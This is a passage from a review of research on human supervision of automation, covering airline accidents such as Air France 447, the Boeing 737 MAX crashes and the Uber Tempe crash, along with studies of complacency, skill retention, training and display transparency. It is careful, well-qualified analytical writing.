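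Robert de Boer and Dekker compared the two explanations in a survey of airline pilots published in 2017. The pilots' accounts of their surprises fitted the sensemaking explanation better, but this is modest support. People who describe a surprise already know how it ended, and may remember their reasoning as more orderly than it was. They also cannot report a mode change they never discovered. Pilots might give a sensemaking account of events that an observer would attribute to poor monitoring.

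The dispute matters less to designers than it seems, because better information could help under either explanation. Randall Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that crews can misunderstand what is happening even when the automation performs exactly as designed. He wanted cockpit displays to make clear what the automation's target is, whether it can reach that target, whether it is approaching a limit, whether its data are valid and how the crew can intervene.

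### Anaesthetists adapt to a new monitor

Clinicians face some of the same difficulties. In the 1996 study of heart surgery mentioned earlier, Richard Cook and Woods followed anaesthetists as a hospital introduced a computerised monitoring system. The system combined information that had come from separate devices and could show it in many windows. But the staff had to manage the windows, and this extra work tended to come when the patient needed the most attention.

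Cook and Woods found that the anaesthetists adapted in two ways. In what they called system tailoring, people change the equipment's settings to suit the job. Hollnagel and Dekker describe an example, the routine for setting up the "normal" screen. In task tailoring, people change how they work to suit the equipment, for instance by doing a job earlier so that it does not interrupt them later.

An outsider who visited after the staff had adapted might have concluded that the monitor worked well. The anaesthetists' workarounds hid its faults, much as an automatic controller can hide a blocked pipe. This is a strong reason to observe people while they are learning a new system, since they may later stop seeing the extra steps as a problem. Cook and Woods could see how the staff adapted, but a close study of one system cannot establish whether or how much the extra work harmed patients, or how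 other hospitals fared with other equipment.

### When people prevent harm

Most of this research looked for problems, but the FAA commissioned the University of Michigan to study how operators contribute to safety. For the resulting report, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) reviewed 92 publications and analysed 14 airline accidents in which they judged that the crew had prevented the worst possible outcome. They counted an intervention as successful if the flight ended less badly than it might have, even if people died.

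The best-known case is United Airlines flight 232. On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up and burned on landing, but 185 of the 296 people aboard survived.

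Investigators later had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator. They concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". The case is unusually informative because the simulator trials give some idea of what other qualified people would have achieved. However, the trials did not test how an automatic system designed to steer by engine power would have performed.

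Sarter and colleagues concluded that pilots contribute to safety by dealing with everyday variation such as weather and runway changes, recognising when a checklist does not fit the situation, and solving new problems by trial and error. They also listed good communication, persistence, calmness and a military flying background among the factors that helped. The evidence for such factors is thin. If researchers pick only accidents that crews managed well, they cannot tell whether crews who failed had the same qualities just as often. Sarter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing five accidents in which both engines stopped, with very different outcomes. They attributed the differences partly to the crews' responses, but the circumstances also varied.

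The same report reviewed whether airlines need a second pilot on board and described a 2014 experiment by Joel Lachter and others. Pairs of pilots flew difficult simulated scenarios either side by side or from separate rooms with a voice link. Performance and workload hardly differed, but the pilots preferred to sit together, and when apart they were sometimes unsure who was doing what. Relying only on the pilots' opinions would have led to a different conclusion than measuring only their performance.

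Accidents are rare, so some researchers have looked for successful interventions on ordinary flights. Kiernan, Cross and Scharf (2020), in *Developing a Taxonomy for Success in Commercial Pilot Behaviors*, interviewed airline pilots and sorted the actions they described into anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning, the four abilities that Hollnagel associates with resilience. One pilot listened in on the cabin crew's calls and learned early that a passenger might be having a medical problem. Another checked the fuel carefully before flying to Miami in August, when thunderstorms are likely. The researchers counted any action that fitted one of the categories as a success, so preparing for a storm counted whether or not the storm arrived. This is a reasonable way to judge a pilot's skill, but it does not show that the preparation prevented harm.

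*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) examined both good and bad responses. Crews in simulated Boeing 747s and Airbus A330s faced unexpected events, and the researchers traced how each crew divided its attention between immediate control and longer-term goals. Crews who moved between the two frequently and regularly tended to perform better. Industry experts also rated the crews, and their ratings agreed with the analysis. Such ratings are a better check than the pilots' own opinion, although experts may reward a familiar style of flying as well as a safe result.

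Software engineers have a similar role when a large internet service fails. The STELLA report (Woods and others, 2017) came out of a workshop where engineers from several companies reviewed outages they had handled. Engineers cannot see running software directly, so they rely on logs, charts and the results of their commands. Each has a partial picture of the system, which goes out of date as colleagues change the code. The outages they discussed came from unforeseen interactions between components. Some of the underlying weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before a minor event exposed them. The report calls such weaknesses "dark debt" because no one can see them until they cause trouble.

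STELLA reports that the engineers recovered by comparing their partial understandings of the system, forming theories about the fault and testing them, sometimes after the outage had disabled the tools they normally used. This was before companies began handing parts of this work to AI agents. The cases show how people diagnose an unfamiliar failure, but the report does not count successful interventions. The companies brought outages that their engineers had eventually resolved, so the cases don't show how often engineers make an outage worse or cause one.

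### Counting accidents that did not happen

The share of accidents that involve human error is often cited by people who want to remove the human operator, but it does not establish that doing so would make flying safer, because it leaves out all the flights that pilots kept safe. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a presentation by the NASA researcher Holbrook (2019), gave the usual figure of 70% to 80% for civil and military aviation accidents. Holbrook objected that aviation collects large amounts of data about failures and very little about success. He also quoted a 2016 document in which Uber assumed that the fastest route to full autonomy would be the safest for its planned air taxis.

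As a counterweight, Holbrook cited a 2013 estimate from a government and industry group that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. This is a valuable figure because it has a denominator. But it counts malfunctions that pilots managed, and most of them might have done no harm if the pilots had left them alone. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs another number:

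**accidents prevented = flights × share of flights with an intervention × chance that the problem would otherwise have caused an accident**

Suppose an airline makes a million flights and its pilots intervene to deal with a problem on 20% of them, or 200,000. The pilots prevented 200 accidents if one in 1,000 of those problems would otherwise have led to one, but probably none if the chance was one in a million. Nobody has measured this chance, and a small change in the guess can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. A fair assessment would also subtract the accidents that pilots cause and account for what an automatic system designed to work without pilots could have handled.

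In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team wrote that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time taking actions that improve safety. ALPA, a pilots' union, has a stake in this claim because proposals to fly airliners with one pilot could affect its members' jobs. The claim may well be right, but it depends on which actions count as improving safety. If every routine check counts, the total will be very large and will be little help in estimating how many accidents pilots prevent.

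Researchers are now trying to collect better records of normal work. In one project, reported in Aviation Week, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and NASA record pilots as they review their own flights and explain what they did. The team then searches the recordings for signs that a crew anticipated a problem, planned for it or coordinated a response. This should produce a fuller list of what pilots do, including actions they would never have reported as incidents. Researchers could test which of those actions matter by running the same event in a simulator with and without the pilot's intervention. However, they can only simulate events that somebody has thought to program, and human judgement may matter most in unforeseen ones.

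## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study failures that researchers could not stage in an experiment. Flight recorders capture the aircraft's movements, the positions of its controls and the crew's voices, and self-driving test cars log what their sensors detect. From these records, investigators can often establish what a supervisor could see, how long they had to act and what control they still had. In the cases below, an autopilot handed control of a working Airbus back to its crew, software on two Boeings kept counteracting the pilots' inputs, and a test car in Arizona gave its operator a fifth of a second's warning.

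### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the trouble began when something obstructed the aircraft's pitot tubes, forward-facing sensors that measure the pressure of oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed.

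France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The times below are in minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

- **0:00.** Ice crystals block the tubes, and the airspeed readings disagree. The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle. The flight-control computers switch to a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. The captain is on his rest break, so two co-pilots have the aircraft.
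- **0:00 to 0:46.** The co-pilot at the controls pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs towards 38,000 feet and loses speed.
- **0:46.** A stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds.
- **About 1:35.** The captain returns. At about the same time the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled.
- **4:23.** The aircraft hits the water with its nose up.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Nobody in the cockpit said that the aircraft had stalled.

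The crew could still control the aircraft. Its engines and control surfaces worked throughout, and it was flying level at a safe speed when the autopilot disconnected. If the co-pilot had held the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have continued safely until the pitot tubes cleared, which took about a minute.

The crew also had much of the information they needed, because the displays of altitude, nose angle and engine power were correct. But the A330 had no display of the angle of attack, and its stall warning was misleading. The plane's computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at such low airspeeds. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its deepest. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the speed rose enough for the warning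 to start again. The A330's two control sticks also move independently, so his colleague could not feel how far back he was pulling.

The accident resembles the sudden takeover that Bainbridge described. According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews stayed in control and, apart from a few deliberate descents, kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. So an abrupt handover was hard but usually manageable, and we can't tell from the recordings whether more practice would have saved this crew.

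### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737. If the nose rose too far, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

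*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024) analyses why MCAS was so dangerous when it received false information.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Sensors on the outside of an aircraft sometimes fail, so engineers normally compare two or more. Boeing did not treat MCAS as critical to safety, so the usual extra checks did not apply. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked whether one faulty sensor could set MCAS off, but the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. The crashes led to reviews of the FAA's practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers, although Elias (2019) noted in *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* that Europe uses similar approaches.

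MCAS could push the nose down for ten seconds, stop, and start again five seconds later, and it would keep doing this for as long as the sensor reported that the nose was too high. It could command two units of pitch for every one that a pilot commanded in the opposite direction through the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. It also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' electric switches could move it back.

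Before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, neither the manuals nor the training described MCAS by name. Boeing had meant an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the crash, but the FAA found out only afterwards.

The Lion Air crew were in difficulty before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the faulty left sensor set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it continued for the whole flight. Other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes. The 737 has separate computers and displays for each pilot, and the crew have to work out which side to believe. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but he had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence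 that they finished it. Barshi and colleagues attribute some of this to fear and stress, which make it harder to reason through complicated problems.

The pilots then retracted the flaps, a routine step after takeoff. They did not know that MCAS worked only with the flaps up. When it pushed the nose down, the captain extended the flaps again and corrected the stabiliser with a thumb switch. The flight could have landed safely with the flaps extended, but the pilots retracted them again. The captain kept correcting the stabiliser through 21 activations of MCAS without telling the first officer he was doing so. The aircraft was flying normally when he handed over the controls. The first officer did not use the thumb switch enough, and the aircraft soon entered an unrecoverable dive.

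On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally cuts off the stabiliser's electric motor if a faulty autopilot is driving the nose down. Boeing disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because pilots pull back on the column in exactly the situations MCAS was built for. Barshi and colleagues point out that the same movement could therefore stop a runaway stabiliser or do nothing, depending on which system was at fault, and the pilots had no way to tell which. This is a form of mode error, and the designers could have found it by drawing a diagram of the machine's states and comparing it with what pilots believed.

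The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. They followed the recommended procedure and switched off the electric motor, which stopped MCAS. They were then supposed to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail was too great to do this by hand. They switched the motor back on to use its power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

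### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods use "wrong, strong and silent" for automation that acts on a mistaken picture of the world, has the authority to do harm, and gives its supervisors little indication of what it is doing. They trace the danger to what the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950 called literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the actual world. MCAS, for example, did what would have been right if the aircraft's nose had really been too high.

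They add that this kind of automation is often hard to direct. The Ethiopian crew could use the electric trim motor, which MCAS would take over, or the manual trim wheel, which they could not turn. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, MCAS had poor observability and directability, and its power made both problems worse. A silent system with little power is mostly a nuisance, and a crew has some chance of stopping a powerful one if it clearly shows what it is doing.

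Dekker and Woods also think that the pattern behind the crashes occurs in many industries, and that each industry treats its own case as a one-off. One of their examples is Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose software sent out a large number of unintended orders in 2012 and lost more than $400 million in under an hour. They therefore reject two common reactions to the crashes. Some engineers see a basic design mistake with a standard solution, using more than one sensor, while other people point out that the pilots had a way to escape. Dekker and Woods want developers of any system with high authority to put this kind of misbehaviour at the top of their risk analyses and tests.

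The engineers have a good case about the specific defect, since MCAS would probably not have activated on either flight if it had compared the two sensors. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had added this comparison, limited MCAS to one activation per event, and ensured that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The last two changes concern the supervisor's ability to keep control, so the repair went beyond the sensor. Dekker and Woods have less support for their claim that such incidents occur regularly. They give examples from several industries but do not estimate how often powerful automation acts wrongly or how often its supervisors stop it.

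### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

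The car detected Herzberg in good time but did not understand what she was doing. Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, an article on the investigation, give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other". Each change reset its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. |
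| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her, as if she were standing still. |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, at about 40 miles an hour. |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that it was slowing down. |

Uber had disabled emergency braking and steering in its automated driving system because they behaved erratically, and it relied on the operator to intervene. The Volvo's own emergency braking and driver-alertness monitoring were also inactive while the computer was driving.

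At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car travels 27 metres before braking begins and another 23 metres before it stops, 50 metres in all. By this rough calculation, the driver has to notice a danger at least 2.8 seconds before the car would reach it. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have left the operator ample time. The actual alert came when the car had less than four metres to go, too late for the operator to react to it, so only an operator who was already watching the road could have prevented the collision.

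The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. They gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

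This failure differed from the one in the 737 MAX. The operator had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and Uber had given her a job that consisted almost entirely of watching. But the crash does not demonstrate the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The crew experiments by Skitka and her colleagues suggest that a second person may add less protection than expected, but a colleague in the next seat might still have discouraged the operator from watching a video.

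Uber also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan for the tests. It later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but the company learned what to correct from a death that the human operator was supposed to prevent.

### Patterns in eighteen accidents and incidents

A single accident can show that something is possible. To find patterns, Michael Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation accidents and incidents in a 2025 study, *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*. Investigators usually build their account around the crew's actions, but Rayo and colleagues followed the automation through each event. They traced how mismatches arose between what people expected, what the machines did and what was happening, and how the participants resolved them. Woods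 (2025) lists the results in a set of slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

They found several ways in which automatic systems made trouble worse:

- A system can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover, as MCAS did.
- It can hide a fault in another system by compensating for it. The compensation can also carry the aircraft into an unusual state from which recovery is even harder.
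- A device that is supposed to catch failures can miss one and mislead the crew, or give a false alarm and prompt them to do something harmful.
- Connections between systems can spread a fault that would otherwise have stayed in one place. They can also turn components that appear to back each other up into a single point of failure.
- A crew may not know which system has authority over what, or may receive control late and abruptly.

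Before Lion Air 610 crashed, one bad sensor triggered a false stall warning, made the displays disagree, and activated MCAS. These looked like several problems to the crew, and the number of alerts made it harder to see that they had one cause.

Rayo and colleagues also concluded that crews play a central part in resolving such trouble by reconfiguring the automation, for example by switching off one function and keeping others. Pilots who take over seldom go from full automation to none. The Lion Air captain found one configuration that worked when he extended the flaps, but nothing in the cockpit showed him why it worked. To reconfigure a system, a supervisor needs to know which functions are running and what will happen to the rest if one of them stops.

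Woods thinks designers are adding to the difficulty, because crews increasingly have to monitor automation that monitors other automation. He aims to draw lessons for AI agents. Most of the findings are claims about what automation *can* do. The 18 selected cases support such claims, but they do not show how often automation does these things. The study's title also mentions help, but almost all the listed findings concern interference.

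### What counts as an automation failure

Dekker and Woods argued that many people defined the automation too narrowly when they claimed it had not failed in the 737 MAX crashes. The MCAS software had followed its programming, but MCAS failed badly if it also includes the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of stopping it. Counting only the software makes automation look more reliable than it is, because it assigns most of the failures to something else.

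In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson drew on a close reading of several airliner accidents to propose broadening the idea of automation failure. According to the summary in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), they distinguished elementary failures, in which a component stops doing its job, from systemic failures, in which interactions between components spread trouble. They treated breakdowns between people and automation separately. These occur when a design takes too little account of what people can do, so the machine behaves in ways its users don't expect.

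The journal published several commentaries. Mumaw, who also analysed the MAX accidents with Barshi, argued for better cockpit displays, as described earlier. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) observed that the proposed categories are based on the visible symptoms of design problems, and offered a complementary classification based on Rasmussen's distinction between practised skills, the use of known rules, and reasoning from knowledge. In the Lion Air cockpit, for example, lowering the nose in response to a stick shaker would be a practised skill, and following the airspeed checklist would be the use of a rule. Working out that one sensor was causing all the alerts would have required reasoning, which is slow and suffers under stress.

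The crashes are hard to fit into any one category. On the Lion Air flight, a component failed, the fault spread through connected systems, and the pilots had no way of understanding the result. Counting automation failures by assigning each accident to a single type therefore produces totals that depend on the assignment rules. The categories work better as a list of questions to ask about every accident.

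The Tempe crash is just as hard to classify, because no part of the car broke. The software kept running and changing how it identified the object in the road, so there was no single moment of failure like those in the laboratory experiments.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events. Those who had learned the outcome judged it more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Similarly, a reader who knows that Air France 447 had stalled may find it hard to imagine how the crew missed it. Dekker and Woods add that people who work out afterwards how the crew could have escaped have time and information the crew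 lacked.

Careful investigators try to correct for this by describing what was visible at each moment, but they can still disagree. After Ethiopia published its final report on flight 302, American and French investigators, who had access to the same recordings, objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's performance. Investigators also cannot establish from recordings what a person was thinking. Barshi and colleagues infer from the Lion Air captain's request to fly to a holding point that he no longer feared an immediate stall, but they say they cannot confirm this from the transcript.

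Studying only accidents causes a second problem, because a feature common in accidents may be just as common on safe flights. A study group advising an FAA committee tried to address this by examining thousands of normal flights as well as accidents and incidents (KUNC, 2011). Safety auditors had recorded manual flying errors on one in four of the normal flights, and such errors also appeared in more than half of the accidents.

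Judging how much an error raises the risk of an accident requires comparing accident flights with ordinary ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one accident per million flights, and that manual flying errors occur in 60% of accidents and 25% of all flights. In 100 million flights, the 25 million with an error would have 60 accidents, or 2.4 per million, and the 75 million without one would have 40, or about 0.5 per million. Flights with an error would then be between four and five times as likely to crash, which is a good reason to improve training. But more than 99.999% of them would still end safely, which nobody could learn from the accidents alone. Even this comparison is imperfect, because investigators search a crashed flight for errors much more thoroughly than an auditor searches an ordinary one.

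Accident records leave out successful rescues. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. According to Indonesia's official investigation, they had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim motor after several unexplained nose-down movements, and continued to Jakarta. They had never heard of MCAS, the automated system pushing the nose down, but they were able to stop it. However, they did not report the stick shaker or the use of the cut-off switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no idea what to expect.

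Researchers can learn from comparing crashes with emergencies in which the crew landed safely. In a 2023 report for the FAA, researchers at the US government's Volpe transport centre found from data on normal flights that pilots regularly deal with equipment that fails or behaves unexpectedly. They also compared five well-documented emergencies, including both MAX crashes and Qantas flight 72. On the Qantas flight, in 2008, false angle-of-attack data caused the computers of an Airbus A330 to pitch the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people, but the crew recovered and landed. The initial fault resembled the one on the MAX, but each command lasted only a moment and the aircraft was at 37,000 feet, so the pilots had time and control that the MAX crews lacked. The different outcomes are therefore little evidence of which pilots were more skilful.

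The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a government and industry body that published 29 findings in 2013, studied both accidents and what reduces risk on ordinary flights. It found that pilots often manage risks that the rest of the aviation system leaves to them.

### The nearest human

The operator usually appears in the last few seconds of the events leading to an accident, and so is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the operator's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main cases were Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

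The legal aftermath in Tempe fits her description fairly well. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Yet the NTSB had identified serious failures by Uber, including in how it supervised Vasquez.

The 737 MAX is a partial counterexample to Elish's argument that operators take more than their share of the blame. Some early commentary blamed the pilots, but attention later turned to Boeing, which agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Blame does not always stay with the nearest human, particularly after a second crash and several public investigations. Elish closely studied selected cases and how people described them, so her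 work cannot show how often operators are blamed too much.

A supervisor can still be at fault. Vasquez could have watched the road, but the Lion Air pilots could not have learned about the system from their manuals, which left it out. To judge a supervisor fairly, an investigator has to establish what information, time and control that person had. An organisation can check the same things before it appoints someone to the job. Uber already knew that its test car could not brake hard by itself, and it chose to rely on a single operator's attention.

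## Tests of training, displays and shared control

When supervisors have too little information, time or control, their organisation can sometimes redesign the job before an accident exposes the problem. Researchers have tried handing tasks back to the supervisor from time to time, letting trainees see the machine fail, improving the displays, and warning supervisors earlier that they will have to take over. Several of these remedies have worked in experiments, but few of the experiments involved people who do the work for a living.

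### Handing the task back for a while

Bainbridge suggested short spells of manual control to preserve operators' skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether a manual period also improves monitoring. Participants did much the same tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, over three 30-minute sessions, while an automatic routine monitored the engine. One group did the engine task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. For the remaining participants, the task stayed automated throughout.

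All participants caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that had a manual period detected significantly more failures once the automation was running again. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last through months of the same routine.

Participants did ten minutes of extra work in an hour and a half, on top of tracking a target and managing the fuel. In practice, the operator must also be able to do the job safely by hand, which rules out tasks that are too fast for a person. Interrupting only the people who monitor poorly adds less work, but someone has to identify them. The experimenters could do so because they had planted the failures. A working plant could not rely on its computer for this, because a computer that could detect the faults it misses would not need a supervisor to catch them. The company would have to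 plant harmless test faults instead.

Engineers call the general idea adaptive automation. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes a version in which the computer takes on more work when the operator is busy and less when things are quiet, to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range. The chapter cites seven publications, including the 1996 experiment, as evidence that this can improve performance, workload, awareness or skill. But the operator then also has to keep track of how much the computer is doing, and Sarter and Woods found that pilots already lose track of changes the automation makes by itself.

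### Meeting failures in training

Skitka's participants followed wrong instructions even though the experimenters had warned them that the aid made mistakes. Trainees might learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being warned. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. Some of them saw the aid fail during training. Afterwards the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up before accepting a recommendation, which measures complacency directly instead of inferring it from errors.

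Participants who had seen the aid fail checked its advice significantly more, although the training did not necessarily eliminate complacency. Those who followed a false recommendation tended to have checked little, but some people who checked little did not make this error.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a related experiment, also with 24 participants, on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some participants experienced alarms that failed to sound, while others were only told that this could happen. The first group relied less on the alarms and later overlooked fewer faults. But they trusted the diagnoses as much as the others did and were no less likely to follow wrong ones.

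A trainer therefore has to cover each way the machine can fail, which is difficult when the supervisor is there to handle failures nobody has foreseen. Training with realistic combinations of faults may help. According to van Paassen and colleagues, Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. They did not expect that the faulty sensor would also set off many other alarms, which the pilots would already be busy diagnosing. Practising a runaway stabiliser alone in a simulator would have prepared crews poorly for this.

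In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since training reduced some errors but not others. Both experiments were small, and the participants had learned to run the plant for the experiment. Neither shows how a control-room crew would behave a year after the course. More checking also takes time, so a supervisor who checks everything may gain little from the aid.

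### Practising the right manual skills

Pilots have more reason than most supervisors to worry about losing skills, because they may have to fly by hand at any moment. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but had forgotten much of the procedural and mental work.

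Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

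The pilots' handling was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
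| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

All but one of the pilots made at least one of the errors that the researchers scored in this part of the test. Most could still operate the beacon equipment. They made errors because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

Casner and his colleagues also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings that would have identified the fault. When they blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Seven of the 16 said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the rest. Casner and his colleagues suggested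 that such training covers a few familiar failures rather than the general skill of sorting out contradictory evidence.

These results suggest that hand-flying practice alone would mostly maintain the skill that fades least. Pilots also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults, and Casner and colleagues thought computer-based simulators might be good enough for this, which would keep the cost down. They also recommended some flying without the flight director, which works out the control movements and shows them to the pilot, so following it does little to keep instrument scanning sharp. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever turned both off, and none practised with beacons.

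Another possible remedy is for pilots to follow the automation more closely. About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, their thoughts were on something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Paying attention to the automation may preserve these skills, but people who concentrate well may simply be better at both monitoring and flying. Casner and colleagues doubted that anyone can keep their thoughts on a machine that seldom fails.

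The study tested none of these remedies. It also had no earlier measurement of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. All the pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments, so the reassuring result about handling may not apply to people who train on automated aircraft from the start.

Aviation authorities have moved towards more practice in manual flying. The FAA urged airlines in 2013 to encourage it where conditions allow, and returned to the subject in 2022 in broader guidance on managing the flight path. Practising on passenger flights costs little, but pilots may fly slightly less precisely by hand. In Casner's simulator, pilots arriving at the airport strayed from one of 48 assigned altitudes on autopilot and five of 48 by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulator sessions avoid the risk, but the airline has to pay for the simulator, an instructor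 and the crew's time.

### Displays that reveal the automation

Designers often call automation transparent when operators can observe what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the effect of transparency on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In the first two experiments, the displays showed what controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and other automatic devices on individual pieces of equipment were doing. Crews performed better with this information.

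In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the earlier benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advised caution about extending the principle to software that acts as an independent agent. Both the kind of automation and the kind of display differed from those in the other experiments, so it is hard to say which was responsible. Operators may have found it harder to keep track of a procedure than of a valve, or may have disliked watching another screen.

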